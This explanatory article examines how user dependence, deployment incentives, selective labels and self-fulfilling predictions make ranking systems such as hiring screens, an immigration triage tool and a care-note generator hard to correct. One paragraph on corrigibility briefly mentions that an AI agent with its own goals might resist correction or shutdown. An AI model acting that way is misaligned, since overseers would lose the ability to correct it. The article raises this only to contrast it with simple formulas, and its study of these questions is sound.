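# How user dependence and deployment incentives affect the correctability of AI systems that rank people

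## Systems that rank people and what it takes to correct one

A system that ranks people is software that scores, sorts or classifies them so that someone can decide how to treat them. Employers use these systems to choose whom to interview, and lenders use them to decide who gets a loan. Police forces, health insurers, immigration authorities and welfare agencies use them too. Some are machine-learning models trained on past cases, but many are much simpler points formulas or lists of if-then rules that an official could apply by hand. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, discusses AI-based and rule-based systems together.

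All systems that rank people make mistakes. Correctability is how easily someone can find a system's errors while it is in use, reverse them for the people affected and remove them from the system. User dependence can lower correctability when staff can no longer easily do the task without the system or judge its output independently. Deployment incentives can also lower it. These are the money, time or protection from blame that an organisation or its staff gain from using the system as it is.

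### Three kinds of system

Hiring software is the most familiar kind of ranking system. Workday, an American company, says more than 11,500 organisations use its personnel software. One optional feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares a résumé with a job posting. Another, Spotlight, measures how well an application matches the opening. Each customer switches on and configures these features, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises the company's court filings.

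Other systems recommend what to do with a person. The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It selects cases using fixed rules and lists them in order of priority with a recommended next action. Staff accept or reject the recommendation, and if they accept it, they must still enter the action in the main casework system before it takes effect. The Home Office gave this account to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, and added that the tool "is not trained", so it involves no machine learning. The ICO accepted this explanation in its *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024).

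The Home Office and Privacy International disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office says the tool only proposes which case a caseworker should take up next, and never whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International obtained staff training materials that refer to recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and cases under the settlement scheme for EU citizens, as it reports in *Automating the hostile environment*. The two accounts may be closer than they seem, because a recommendation to take up someone's deportation case next concerns both priority and deportation. Privacy International complained to the regulator in August 2025, in *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*.

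A third kind of system generates records that people later rely on. Social care staff in Newcastle, in the north of England, record their conversations with residents with a tool called Magic Notes. Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording, and a large language model from OpenAI drafts a summary. Staff check and edit the draft, then paste it into the council's case management system, where it becomes the official case note. Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, an entry in a public register of algorithmic tools, reports a scale of up to 6,000 hours of conversation over twelve months. Magic Notes doesn't rank people, but its notes inform care planning and assessments, so an error in a note can affect a decision even when no score is involved.

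### From data to a decision

An invented case shows how the parts connect. Ines applies to be a warehouse shift supervisor at a logistics company. The company uses a four-stage hiring screen it bought from a vendor.

First it turns each CV into a row of facts, such as years of relevant experience and whether the applicant holds a forklift licence. Next a formula turns the row into a score, meant as the chance that the person would do the job well:

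score = 0.20 + 0.08 × years of experience + 0.10 for a licence

The company has set a threshold of 0.60, and the software marks everyone above it "review" and everyone below it "decline". A person or an automated process then acts on the mark. Here, a recruiter reads the "review" pile, and the rest get an automatic email.

Ines has six years of experience and a licence, which should give her a score of 0.78. But she held two job titles at the same employer, and the software kept only the latest, which covers one year. Her score is therefore 0.38, and she gets the email.

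*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives a general form of this process. Let *y* be 1 if the person has the property that the decision-maker cares about (will repay the loan, would do the job well) and 0 if not. The ideal decision equals *y*. Nobody can observe *y* at the time of the decision, so the decision-maker instead uses *p*(*x*), the probability that *y* is 1 given the person's features *x*, and says yes when *p*(*x*) is above a threshold *τ*. In practice nobody knows *p* either, so the actual decision compares *τ* with a model's estimate of *p*, calculated from the features on file, which may be false.

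A wrong rejection can therefore have different causes. The data on file may be false, as with Ines. The data may be true but the estimate bad, for instance because the formula gives no credit for running a military supply depot. Or the data and the estimate may both be right, and the person would have done the job well despite a low chance of doing so. Of 100 applicants with a true chance of 0.3, about 30 would have done the job well. The rule rejects all 100, as the company intended.

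The threshold is also a choice, and Freiesleben and his co-authors treat it as an ethical one because it fixes how many mistakes of each kind the decision-maker will tolerate. If the company lowered it to 0.35, Ines would get through even with the false data, but so would many people the company would rather not interview.

Many systems have no written threshold. If a recruiter receives a sorted list and opens the first thirty applications, the cut-off is wherever the recruiter stops, and it moves with the number of applicants. Software may also apply a cut-off without a person involved. According to the National Law Review, two applicants suing Eightfold, another seller of hiring software, allege that the company scored candidates from zero to five and that low scorers were screened out before any human looked at them.

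### Who builds, who uses, who is judged

Every example has four roles. The vendor builds or sells the system. The deployer is the organisation that applies it to people. The user works with the output, and the affected person is the person the system scores, ranks or describes.

| Role | Hiring screen | IPIC | Magic Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Workday | Home Office, which wrote the rules itself | Beam Up Limited |
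| Deployer | The employer | Home Office | Newcastle City Council |
| User | Recruiter or hiring manager | Immigration caseworker | Adult social care staff |
| Affected person | Job applicant | Migrant with a case on file | Resident who seeks or receives care |

With most software, the person who depends on it also suffers when it fails. An accountant whose spreadsheet adds up wrongly has both a reason and the means to find out why. With systems that rank people, the user and the affected person are rarely the same. The recruiter depends on the hiring screen, which works well for the recruiter if it leaves a short list of decent candidates. Its error about Ines does the recruiter no visible harm, and Ines herself has no access to the system and no working relationship with anyone who does.

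The authority to correct an error may also be split between the vendor and its customer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a proposed class action from 2023, job applicants allege that Workday's software screened them out by race, sex, age and disability. A federal judge let most of the amended claims proceed in June 2026. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports Workday's reply that its recruiting tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". In November Workday described itself to the court as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The hearing on whether the applicants can sue as a group is set for March 2027. Whoever wins, a recruiter still cannot change how the vendor's software compares a résumé with a posting, and the vendor still cannot reopen a customer's vacancy.

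### The five steps of correction

Fully correcting an error like the one about Ines takes five steps. Somebody has to notice the error and report it to a person with the authority to act, and that person has to accept that it is an error. The deployer has to reverse the decision for the affected person. Finally, the vendor or deployer has to remove the cause from the system so that the error does not recur with the next applicant who has two job titles.

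Correction can happen at two levels, and either can happen without the other. Case-level correction reverses one wrong decision about one person. System-level correction changes or stops the system so that the same error does not recur.

**Noticing.** Ines knows her own work history, so she could spot the mistake if she saw the row of facts, but she sees only an email about closer matches. The recruiter could see the row but never opens her file. Many applicants do not know that an employer uses such software, which experts told Reuters is one reason there have been few lawsuits. Fortune (2026) reported that the plaintiffs in the Eightfold case say applicants could not view or correct the information about them.

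More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim against Workday, and to qualify they must show that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority "there is no evidence" of this. It also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from the nearly 500 that had not. This may be a reason to doubt that the software caused the rejections, as Workday argues, but it also means that an applicant cannot tell from a rejection whether any software was involved.

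Users are better placed to notice errors when they have their own knowledge of the case. A social worker who was in the room can compare a draft note with the conversation. Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* that social workers in research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had caught false reports of suicidal ideation in drafts, though the time they spent on checking ranged from a few minutes to hours. A recruiter who has never met Ines has no first-hand knowledge to check against. Auditors can also look for errors across many cases. The Home Office says it tests a random sample of data from IPIC's features and rules every year.

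**Reporting.** Suppose Ines guesses that something went wrong and writes to the address on the job advertisement. Her message reaches an assistant who can do little more than resend the rejection email. The assistant's manager could reopen her application but does not know how the software reads CVs. The vendor knows but has no dealings with applicants. Formal channels may not cover the complaint either. Under "Appeals and review" in the Newcastle register entry, staff will take notes by hand if a resident objects to the use of Magic Notes, but the entry includes no procedure for a resident who thinks a finished note is wrong. The council may well have another route for such complaints, but the resident has to find it.

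**Acceptance.** The message then reaches the head of recruitment, who has to decide whether there was an error. Ines's error is the easiest kind to prove, a false fact that documents contradict. If the formula had undervalued her experience, she would have to dispute a statistical estimate. If she were one of the 30 in 100 who do well despite the odds, the company could agree that she would have been good at the job and still deny having made a mistake. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision. Ines may have enough to get a review but not to change the outcome, particularly if the reviewer assumes the score is right and expects her to prove otherwise.

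**Reversal.** The head of recruitment agrees that the software got the applicant's history wrong, but the company has already filled the job. It can apologise, correct her file and invite her to apply again, but it can't give her the interview she should have had. A wrong decision gets harder to reverse with each later decision that builds on it, and the software may also limit the time for reversing it. According to Privacy International, staff using IPIC have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. Correcting an error in a social care file means removing it from the official case note and any assessment that relied on it.

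**Removal.** Suppose the vacancy was still open and Ines gets her interview. The software still drops earlier job titles, and the recruiter, having solved the immediate problem, has no particular reason to write to the vendor. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how a fault might persist in this way in one municipality. Complaints there go to the department concerned and then to the caseworker responsible for the case, and according to the system's documentation, nobody tracks error metrics. Complaints may therefore stay separate, so that no one sees a pattern and no request for a change reaches the developers. The study inferred this possible failure from documents and interviews, and did not observe it happening.

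Who benefits from a repair also depends on who makes it. If the logistics company tells its staff to look out for double job titles, only its own applicants benefit. If the vendor repairs the software, every customer gets the repair, but applicants already rejected stay rejected unless someone reviews their files. Withdrawing a system also leaves past decisions in place. In 2020, under threat of litigation, the Home Office agreed to withdraw an algorithm that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality, which stopped future sorting but did not itself resolve past refusals.

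A process can look sound at every step and still correct few errors. If each of the five steps worked in four cases out of five, only about a third of errors would be corrected (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If a hundred people suffer from the same defect, system-level correction needs only one of their complaints to reach the vendor. With independent chances, at least one almost certainly would, but the chances are not independent. If nobody tells applicants what the software recorded about them, all hundred fail at the first step.

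### Accuracy, recourse, contestability and corrigibility

An accurate system can still be uncorrectable, because correctability depends mostly on what people do with the system's output. A hiring screen might judge 98 per cent of 10,000 applicants correctly, but if the company has no working way to reverse a decision, all 200 errors stand. A screen that judges only 95 per cent correctly would make 500 errors, but if the company found and reversed nine in ten of them, 50 would remain.

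Accuracy figures can also measure the wrong thing. Beam reports that Magic Notes transcribes with 98 per cent accuracy. If that is a count of words, the transcript of an hour of steady talk, at roughly 150 words a minute, would contain about 180 wrong words, most of them harmless. But the figure covers only transcription, and a summary of a perfect transcript can still include suicidal thoughts that nobody expressed.

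Recourse is what a person can change to get a better result next time. Huang and Grote give the example of a rejected applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. Advice of this kind assumes the decision was correct. It would be absurd for Ines, who has five more years of experience than the software recorded. Based on the formula and her file, she would learn that three more years would have met the threshold. The advice might make her suspicious, which would be useful, but Huang and Grote conclude that explanations of this type are an inefficient way to detect errors in data.

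Contestability starts from the opposite assumption, that the decision may have been wrong. It is the ability to challenge a past decision as an error. Huang and Grote define it by the information a person needs as a basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke the decision. They treat whether the model as a whole is reliable enough to use as a separate question for experts and institutions. They also assume, for simplicity, that the decision is fully automated. In most systems that rank people, a user makes the final decision, so a challenger has to deal with the user's reasoning as well as how the software produced the ranking.

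Correctability is broader than contestability because it also includes the fifth step and errors that a user or an auditor finds but the affected person never hears about. A lender that promptly reversed every credit refusal that a customer challenged would be highly contestable. But if it never told its vendor about any of them, the same kinds of refusals would continue, and customers who did not complain would still be denied credit.

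Deployers sometimes resist disclosure by arguing that people would use the information to cheat. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) distinguishes three ways a person might use knowledge of a system: gaming it, correcting an error, and acquiring a real qualification. Gaming, for example by lying about work experience, makes decisions worse because it turns a correct rejection into a wrong acceptance. The other two make decisions better. The Home Office made the gaming argument about IPIC, and the regulator agreed that releasing the withheld details would likely help people evade immigration control. Privacy International replies that knowing what kinds of recommendations a tool makes does not reveal how it makes them. Whichever side is right about disclosing a system's rules, the argument for withholding a person's own data is much weaker. Ines could check what the software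 recorded about her job history without learning how many points a year of experience is worth.

Correctability differs from corrigibility, a term from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. A corrigible AI agent does not resist when people try to correct it, modify it or shut it down. The concern is that a system with goals of its own might protect them. A points formula has no goals. An engineer could change the logistics company's threshold from 0.60 to 0.50 in a minute, and nothing in the software would prevent it.

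In the systems discussed here, resistance to correction comes from people and institutions. The recruiter may no longer have the time to read four hundred CVs, or be in the habit of doing so. The company may have cut its recruitment team because of the software. Changing or stopping a system can get harder from year to year, a process known as entrenchment. Small design choices can add to the resistance. Privacy International found that Home Office staff have to write an explanation when they reject an IPIC recommendation, but not when they accept one.

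## How acting on a score hides its mistakes

Correcting a score starts with noticing its errors. The obvious way to find them is to compare the score with what later happened, such as whether the borrower repaid or the new supervisor did the job well. This works badly once people act on the score, because some outcomes never happen when the deployer turns people away, and others happen partly because of the score itself. Both problems get worse the more closely users follow the system.

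### The outcomes an employer never sees

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a company that uses a hiring screen like the one that rejected Ines. The screen passes 200, and the company hires them all. A year later, 140 are doing well and 60 are doing badly, so the company can count 60 mistakes. Of the 800 rejected applicants, 120 would also have done well, but the company has no way of counting those mistakes.

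The company might conclude that its screen is right seven times out of ten. But its records would look the same if 560 of the 800 rejected applicants would have done well. That is also 70 per cent, so the screen would be no better than choosing applicants at random.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is the recorded outcome for a person, and it is selective when an earlier decision determines whether the outcome can be recorded. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) uses the example of child protection, where an agency learns whether a report of maltreatment was well founded only if staff investigate it. If they wrongly decide not to, the error goes unseen and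 may leave a child in danger.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem as a consultant to a small-loans company. When the model would have rejected an applicant whom the loan officers had approved, D'Amour could check its judgment against whether the borrower repaid. There was no repayment record to check when the officers had refused someone the model would have approved. Bad loans mostly hurt the lender and appear in its accounts, but wrongly refusing a good borrower mostly hurts the borrower, and the mistake goes unrecorded.

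Statistical methods can recover some of the missing outcomes, but only from variation in past decisions. Before the company bought its screen, recruiters disagreed with one another and sometimes hired people the screen would have rejected. An analyst can give those unusual hires extra weight so that they stand in for similar people who were not hired. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that such data support a definite estimate if the records include every factor that affected both the decisions and the outcomes, and if every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance. If the decision-maker saw things that the records omit, the analyst can estimate only a range without further assumptions.

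A strictly applied threshold breaks the second condition, because everyone below it has no chance of being accepted. Reweighting cannot help with kinds of people who appear only among the rejected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that the standard corrections often fail even when there are no hidden factors. Differences between decision-makers are another source of evidence. If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, the behavior of people released by lenient judges gives some evidence of how those held by strict judges would have behaved. But if all the judges follow the same score, their release rates converge and this evidence disappears too.

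Lenders have tried to fill the gap by guessing how rejected customers would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could test it properly because they had a sample of loans that a lender approved at random, which very few researchers have had. Testing a scoring model only on accepted customers made it look better than it was. Reject inference improved the models only modestly. Their method for evaluating models was worth more, raising estimated profit by about 8 per cent when used to decide what share of applicants to accept.

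There is less evidence on hiring software. Narayanan (2025) writes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that vendors advertise the bias audits they have passed but, as far as he knows, have never let independent auditors test whether their tools predict job performance.

### Hiring 40 of the rejected

The direct way to learn about the 800 is to hire some of them anyway. If the company picks 40 by lot, about 6 will do well, which gives an estimate of 15 per cent. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

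1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.11

so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 26 per cent, or roughly 30 to 210 of the 800 people. That is enough to rule out the possibility that the screen is no better than a hat. It is a poor measure of how many good applicants the screen misses. Halving the margin would take about four times as many hires.

About 34 of the 40 rejected applicants hired for the trial will do badly. If they take places that would have gone to applicants the screen passed, the company should expect 12 failures anyway, so the trial adds 22. If each failed hire costs £5,000, an invented figure, the extra failures cost £110,000. The company could spread the expense by hiring 40 a year for five years, which would reduce the margin of error to about 5 points, provided the job and the applicants stayed much the same.

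The trial shows how many good people the screen rejects, but little about which ones. Six successes are too few to establish a statistical pattern. A manager who read all six files might still notice that two of the people, like Ines, had held two job titles at one employer.

### When the score changes the outcome

A lender does see the outcome for customers it accepts, but its score may have influenced that outcome. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it affects the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

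Some invented numbers show where this leads. Take borrowers of one type, of whom 10 per cent would default at the bank's lowest rate. The bank charges more when it predicts more risk, and each 10 points of predicted risk adds 5 points of actual risk:

actual default rate = 0.10 + 0.5 × predicted default rate

The bank's first model, trained on poor data, predicts that 30 per cent of borrowers will default, and 25 per cent do. After retraining, it predicts 25 per cent, and 22.5 per cent default. Each retraining halves the gap between prediction and outcome, until the prediction settles at 20 per cent, which matches the actual default rate. The score now looks perfectly calibrated in the bank's data, even though half of those defaults would not have happened at the lowest interest rate.

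Perdomo and colleagues call a model at such a resting point performatively stable. Let θ stand for the model's settings (here just the predicted rate), and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when the bank uses that model. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about one person, Z. Then θ_PS is performatively stable if

θ_PS = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

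No other model has a smaller average error on the data produced by using this model, so retraining on that data would return the same model.

Repeated retraining does not always reach a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε is the sensitivity of the data to a change in the model. The constant γ is the minimum steepness with which the loss curves around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model's settings change. With squared error, γ and β are both 2, and in the bank example ε is 0.5, so the condition holds. If each 10 points of predicted risk added 12 points of actual risk, the predictions would climb with every retraining. In another of their examples, a high prediction produces a low outcome and vice versa, so retraining alternates between high and low predictions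 forever.

A stable model need not be a good one, because the definition compares it with its rivals only on data that it produced itself. Suppose the bank used a model that predicted no defaults at all. Every borrower would get the lowest rate, and 10 per cent would default. The average squared error would be 0.10, against 0.16 for the stable model. A score that is wrong by ten points therefore does better, on an ordinary measure of accuracy, than one that is exactly calibrated. (Profit is a separate matter, since higher rates also bring in more interest.)

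The distance between the stable model and the best one depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the two are close when the response is weak, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges on the worst model available. The bank could not detect this from its own data. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares a stable model to an echo chamber because the data it generates never count against it. The bank can confirm that a model is stable using data it already has, but to confirm that the model is the best, it would have to know how borrowers would respond to every other model it might have used, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains.

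Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank could instead predict default separately for each interest rate. This would show how the rate affects default, but the bank would need data on similar borrowers who had paid different rates, and a bank that sets rates strictly by score has few such borrowers.

This work shows what can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. Perdomo and colleagues used a real credit data set in their experiment but simulated the borrowers' reactions, which they modeled as changes to the information on file, not as defaults caused by high rates. The theory doesn't determine how much high interest rates increase defaults at any actual lender, so that has to be measured.

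### Accurate models that harm patients

In medicine, a prediction can decide who gets treatment, so a model may help cause the deaths it predicts. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when such a model would still look accurate after its predictions had guided treatment.

In their leading example, a hypothetical hospital has been giving radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and keeps treating only the patients with the best outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts a poor outlook for them and they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping.

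Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When everyone is treated, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group survive six months. When the fast group is no longer treated, only 30 of them survive, while the slow group still has 70 survivors. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. With these invented numbers, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 even though 20 more patients have died.

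Van Amsterdam and his co-authors proved a general version for a simple setting in which there is one yes-or-no feature (such as fast or slow growth), the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. The meaning of a higher AUC then depends on which of those two policies the hospital had.

| Whom the new policy treats | Earlier policy | A higher AUC after introduction means |
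|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harm |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Benefit |
| Patients with a poor predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit |
| Patients with a poor predicted outcome | Treat no one | Harm |

A lower AUC means the opposite in each row, so a hospital that withdraws a model because its AUC has fallen might be losing one that saved lives.

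Checking a model's calibration does not solve this problem. A model is calibrated if, for example, 20 per cent of the patients to whom it gives a 20 per cent risk have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has done nothing useful, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference.

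These results come from theorems and numerical experiments, with no patient data, and real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one. The practical warning still seems logically right to me, but it applies mainly to monitoring that tracks only accuracy, rather than to medicine as a whole.

The American and European medicines regulators both recommend checking models after they are introduced, and van Amsterdam and colleagues find that the guidance centres on predictive performance.

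Retraining can make the problem worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10 per cent chance of survival. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9 per cent chance, so they don't get ECMO and they die. The retrained model then gives the next such patients a 0 per cent chance. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will not find out. The article also describes the reverse case, in which a warning of septic shock prompts treatment that prevents it, so the warning looks like a false alarm.

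*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would slow the feedback loop but leave less data to learn from, and a hospital that always followed the model would have almost none.

### Keeping a comparison group

A deployer can also have some decisions made without the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this in Dane County, Wisconsin, using the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points formula based on age and criminal history. A judge saw the score and its recommendation in 948 randomly chosen bail hearings and decided another 943 without them.

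The method solves part of the selective labels problem. Imagine 1,000 hearings in each group. Without the score, the judge releases 700 people without bail, and 100 of them miss court. With the score, the judge releases 680 without bail, and 90 of them miss court. Because the hearings were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would miss court if released without bail. The group with the score has 10 fewer such people among those released, so it must have 10 more among those who had to post bail. The judge demanded bail from 20 more people in that group, so the other 10 would have come to court anyway. The score has prevented 10 wrong releases and caused 10 unnecessary bail demands.

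In the real trial, the judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but did not classify defendants more accurately. The formula alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who would not have offended. Ordinary court records could not have shown this. *Triage Score* (2026) has since used a second trial of the same formula, in Utah, to look for better decision rules.

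D'Amour explains, however, that a comparison group gives only a range of possible results for an algorithm acting alone, because nobody sees the outcomes of people the algorithm would have accepted but humans refused. The hiring company would learn about its 120 lost applicants only if recruiters working without the screen hired some of them.

The trial may also change how people use the score. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that a judge who sees a score in only half of all cases may ignore it to stay consistent, and might follow it much more if it appeared every time. The Dane County result could then understate the effect of full use, whether helpful or harmful. Raji and Liu's evidence comes from models and simulations, so the Dane County judge may or may not have behaved this way. Giving the score to some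 judges and not others would reduce the problem but require many more judges.

Staggered introduction is often easier to arrange. If an agency has to install a system in 20 offices over two years, it can choose the order at random and compare the offices that have the system with those still waiting. Unlike a simple before-and-after comparison, this can separate the system's effect from other changes over the same period. But the comparison ends when the last office gets the system. If a loan takes three years to go bad, the agency may have no offices left without the system by the time it can measure the result. Balcarcel and colleagues note that trials in general can take years, and that the model may be out of date when they finish.

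### The objection to deciding by lot

Random admission is the only one of these methods that reliably reaches people whom everyone would otherwise reject. It is also the hardest to defend, because two applicants with the same score get different answers by chance, and anyone the company passes over to make room for the trial has particular reason to complain.

The reply is that the unmeasured error already harms people. In the hiring example, 120 capable applicants miss out on a job in every round. A threshold is also less principled than it looks when it separates applicants who score 0.59 and 0.61, a difference well within the model's error.

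This reply is strongest when random selection gives people something they would otherwise be refused and failure does little harm. Hiring 40 extra people on probation fits these conditions fairly well, although some may leave a secure job for one they soon lose. A loan is harder to justify, since a borrower who defaults can end up worse off than one who was refused. Releasing defendants at random is harder still, because a victim of a new crime never agreed to take part. A child protection agency could reasonably investigate a random sample of low-scoring reports, although this would intrude on some blameless families, but it could not reasonably ignore a random sample of high-scoring ones.

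Deployers can expect fewer failures if they draw most of the sample from just below the threshold, although they then learn less about people with very low scores. Where deciding cases at random would be indefensible, they can randomise what the user sees, as in Dane County, and leave a person to decide every case. Either kind of trial is justified only if the deployer is willing to act on the result. If the hiring company would keep its screen unchanged whether the result was 4 per cent or 26 per cent, it has no good reason to put 40 people through the trial.

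## How users come to depend on a system

A company might measure its screening system's mistakes and still be unable to act on the result, because its recruiters can no longer work without the system. This can happen in four ways. Recruiters may check the output less because it is usually right. They may lose the skill of judging an applicant unaided. The company may no longer have the old procedure or its staff, forms and budget. Or recruiters may still be able to judge well but follow the score because it protects them from blame.

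Frequent agreement with a system does not prove that its users depend on it. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but often followed the tool, and the European Data Protection Supervisor treats this as a classic case of uncritical deference to a machine. That may be right, but officers who had studied every file and agreed with the tool would have left the same record. To distinguish deference from independent agreement, a researcher needs cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

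### Checking less

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It can begin as a sensible way to save effort. Suppose a hiring screen misreads one CV in 50, and a recruiter needs five minutes to check the software's reading of a CV against the original. The recruiter then spends a little over four hours, on average, to find each error. If the vendor improves the software to one error in 200, that time rises to nearly 17 hours. Most people would stop checking well before then, so users of a more accurate system may be less likely to catch each error that remains.

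*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the main experiments on doctors. In one, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 82 and 46 per cent for the most experienced. Experience therefore reduced the effect of the suggestions but did not remove it. Part of each gap comes from the help that a correct suggestion gives, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in three cases out of ten.

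A system can also mislead people by failing to give a warning. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI. The study was small and had an unusually high share of errors, but it is the closer parallel to a hiring screen, where nothing draws the recruiter's attention to the people wrongly rejected.

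Training may not be enough to prevent this. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a language model's advice. The half who received advice with serious errors planted in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the other half. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

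The design of the task also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. People sceptical of AI caught more errors. Home Office staff face similar extra work when they reject a recommendation from the immigration tool.

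Automation bias may be weaker at work than in these experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online crowdworkers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers may simply have been hurrying to the next paid task. The four studies that found no bias had all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. The evidence was much weaker in studies that did find bias in experts doing their real work.

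### Losing the ability to judge unaided

A user who has stopped checking could start again tomorrow, provided the skill is still there. Ordinary trials do not measure this, because they compare people who have a system with people who do not, and never take it away. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define the missing comparisons. Suppose a bank tests four groups of loan officers on the same day, with these invented results:

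| Loan officers who | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|
| have never had the system | 70 |
| get it today for the first time | 80 |
| have had it for a year | 74 |
| had it for a year and lose it today | 62 |

The immediate effect of the system is a gain of 10. The habituation effect, which compares a year's use with first use, is a loss of 6. The global effect is the sum of the two, a gain of 4, and most trials would report only this figure. The skilling effect, which compares officers who have just lost the system with those who never had it, is a loss of 8. The bank would therefore be better off with the system than without it, but withdrawing it would leave the bank worse off than if it had never bought it.

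Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They propose giving some users the system throughout, withholding it from others, and starting or stopping access for the rest at staggered dates.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on live video but does not rank people. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software, 795 in the three months before it was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 19 doctors had each performed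 more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the fall.

The study's design cannot show that the software caused the decline. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random to the earlier or later period, and the two groups of patients differed in sex and in the use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but others may remain. They did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find, and had too few cases to analyse each doctor separately. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but by an amount that chance could explain. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and speculated that overreliance was part of the cause, according to Fortune (2025).

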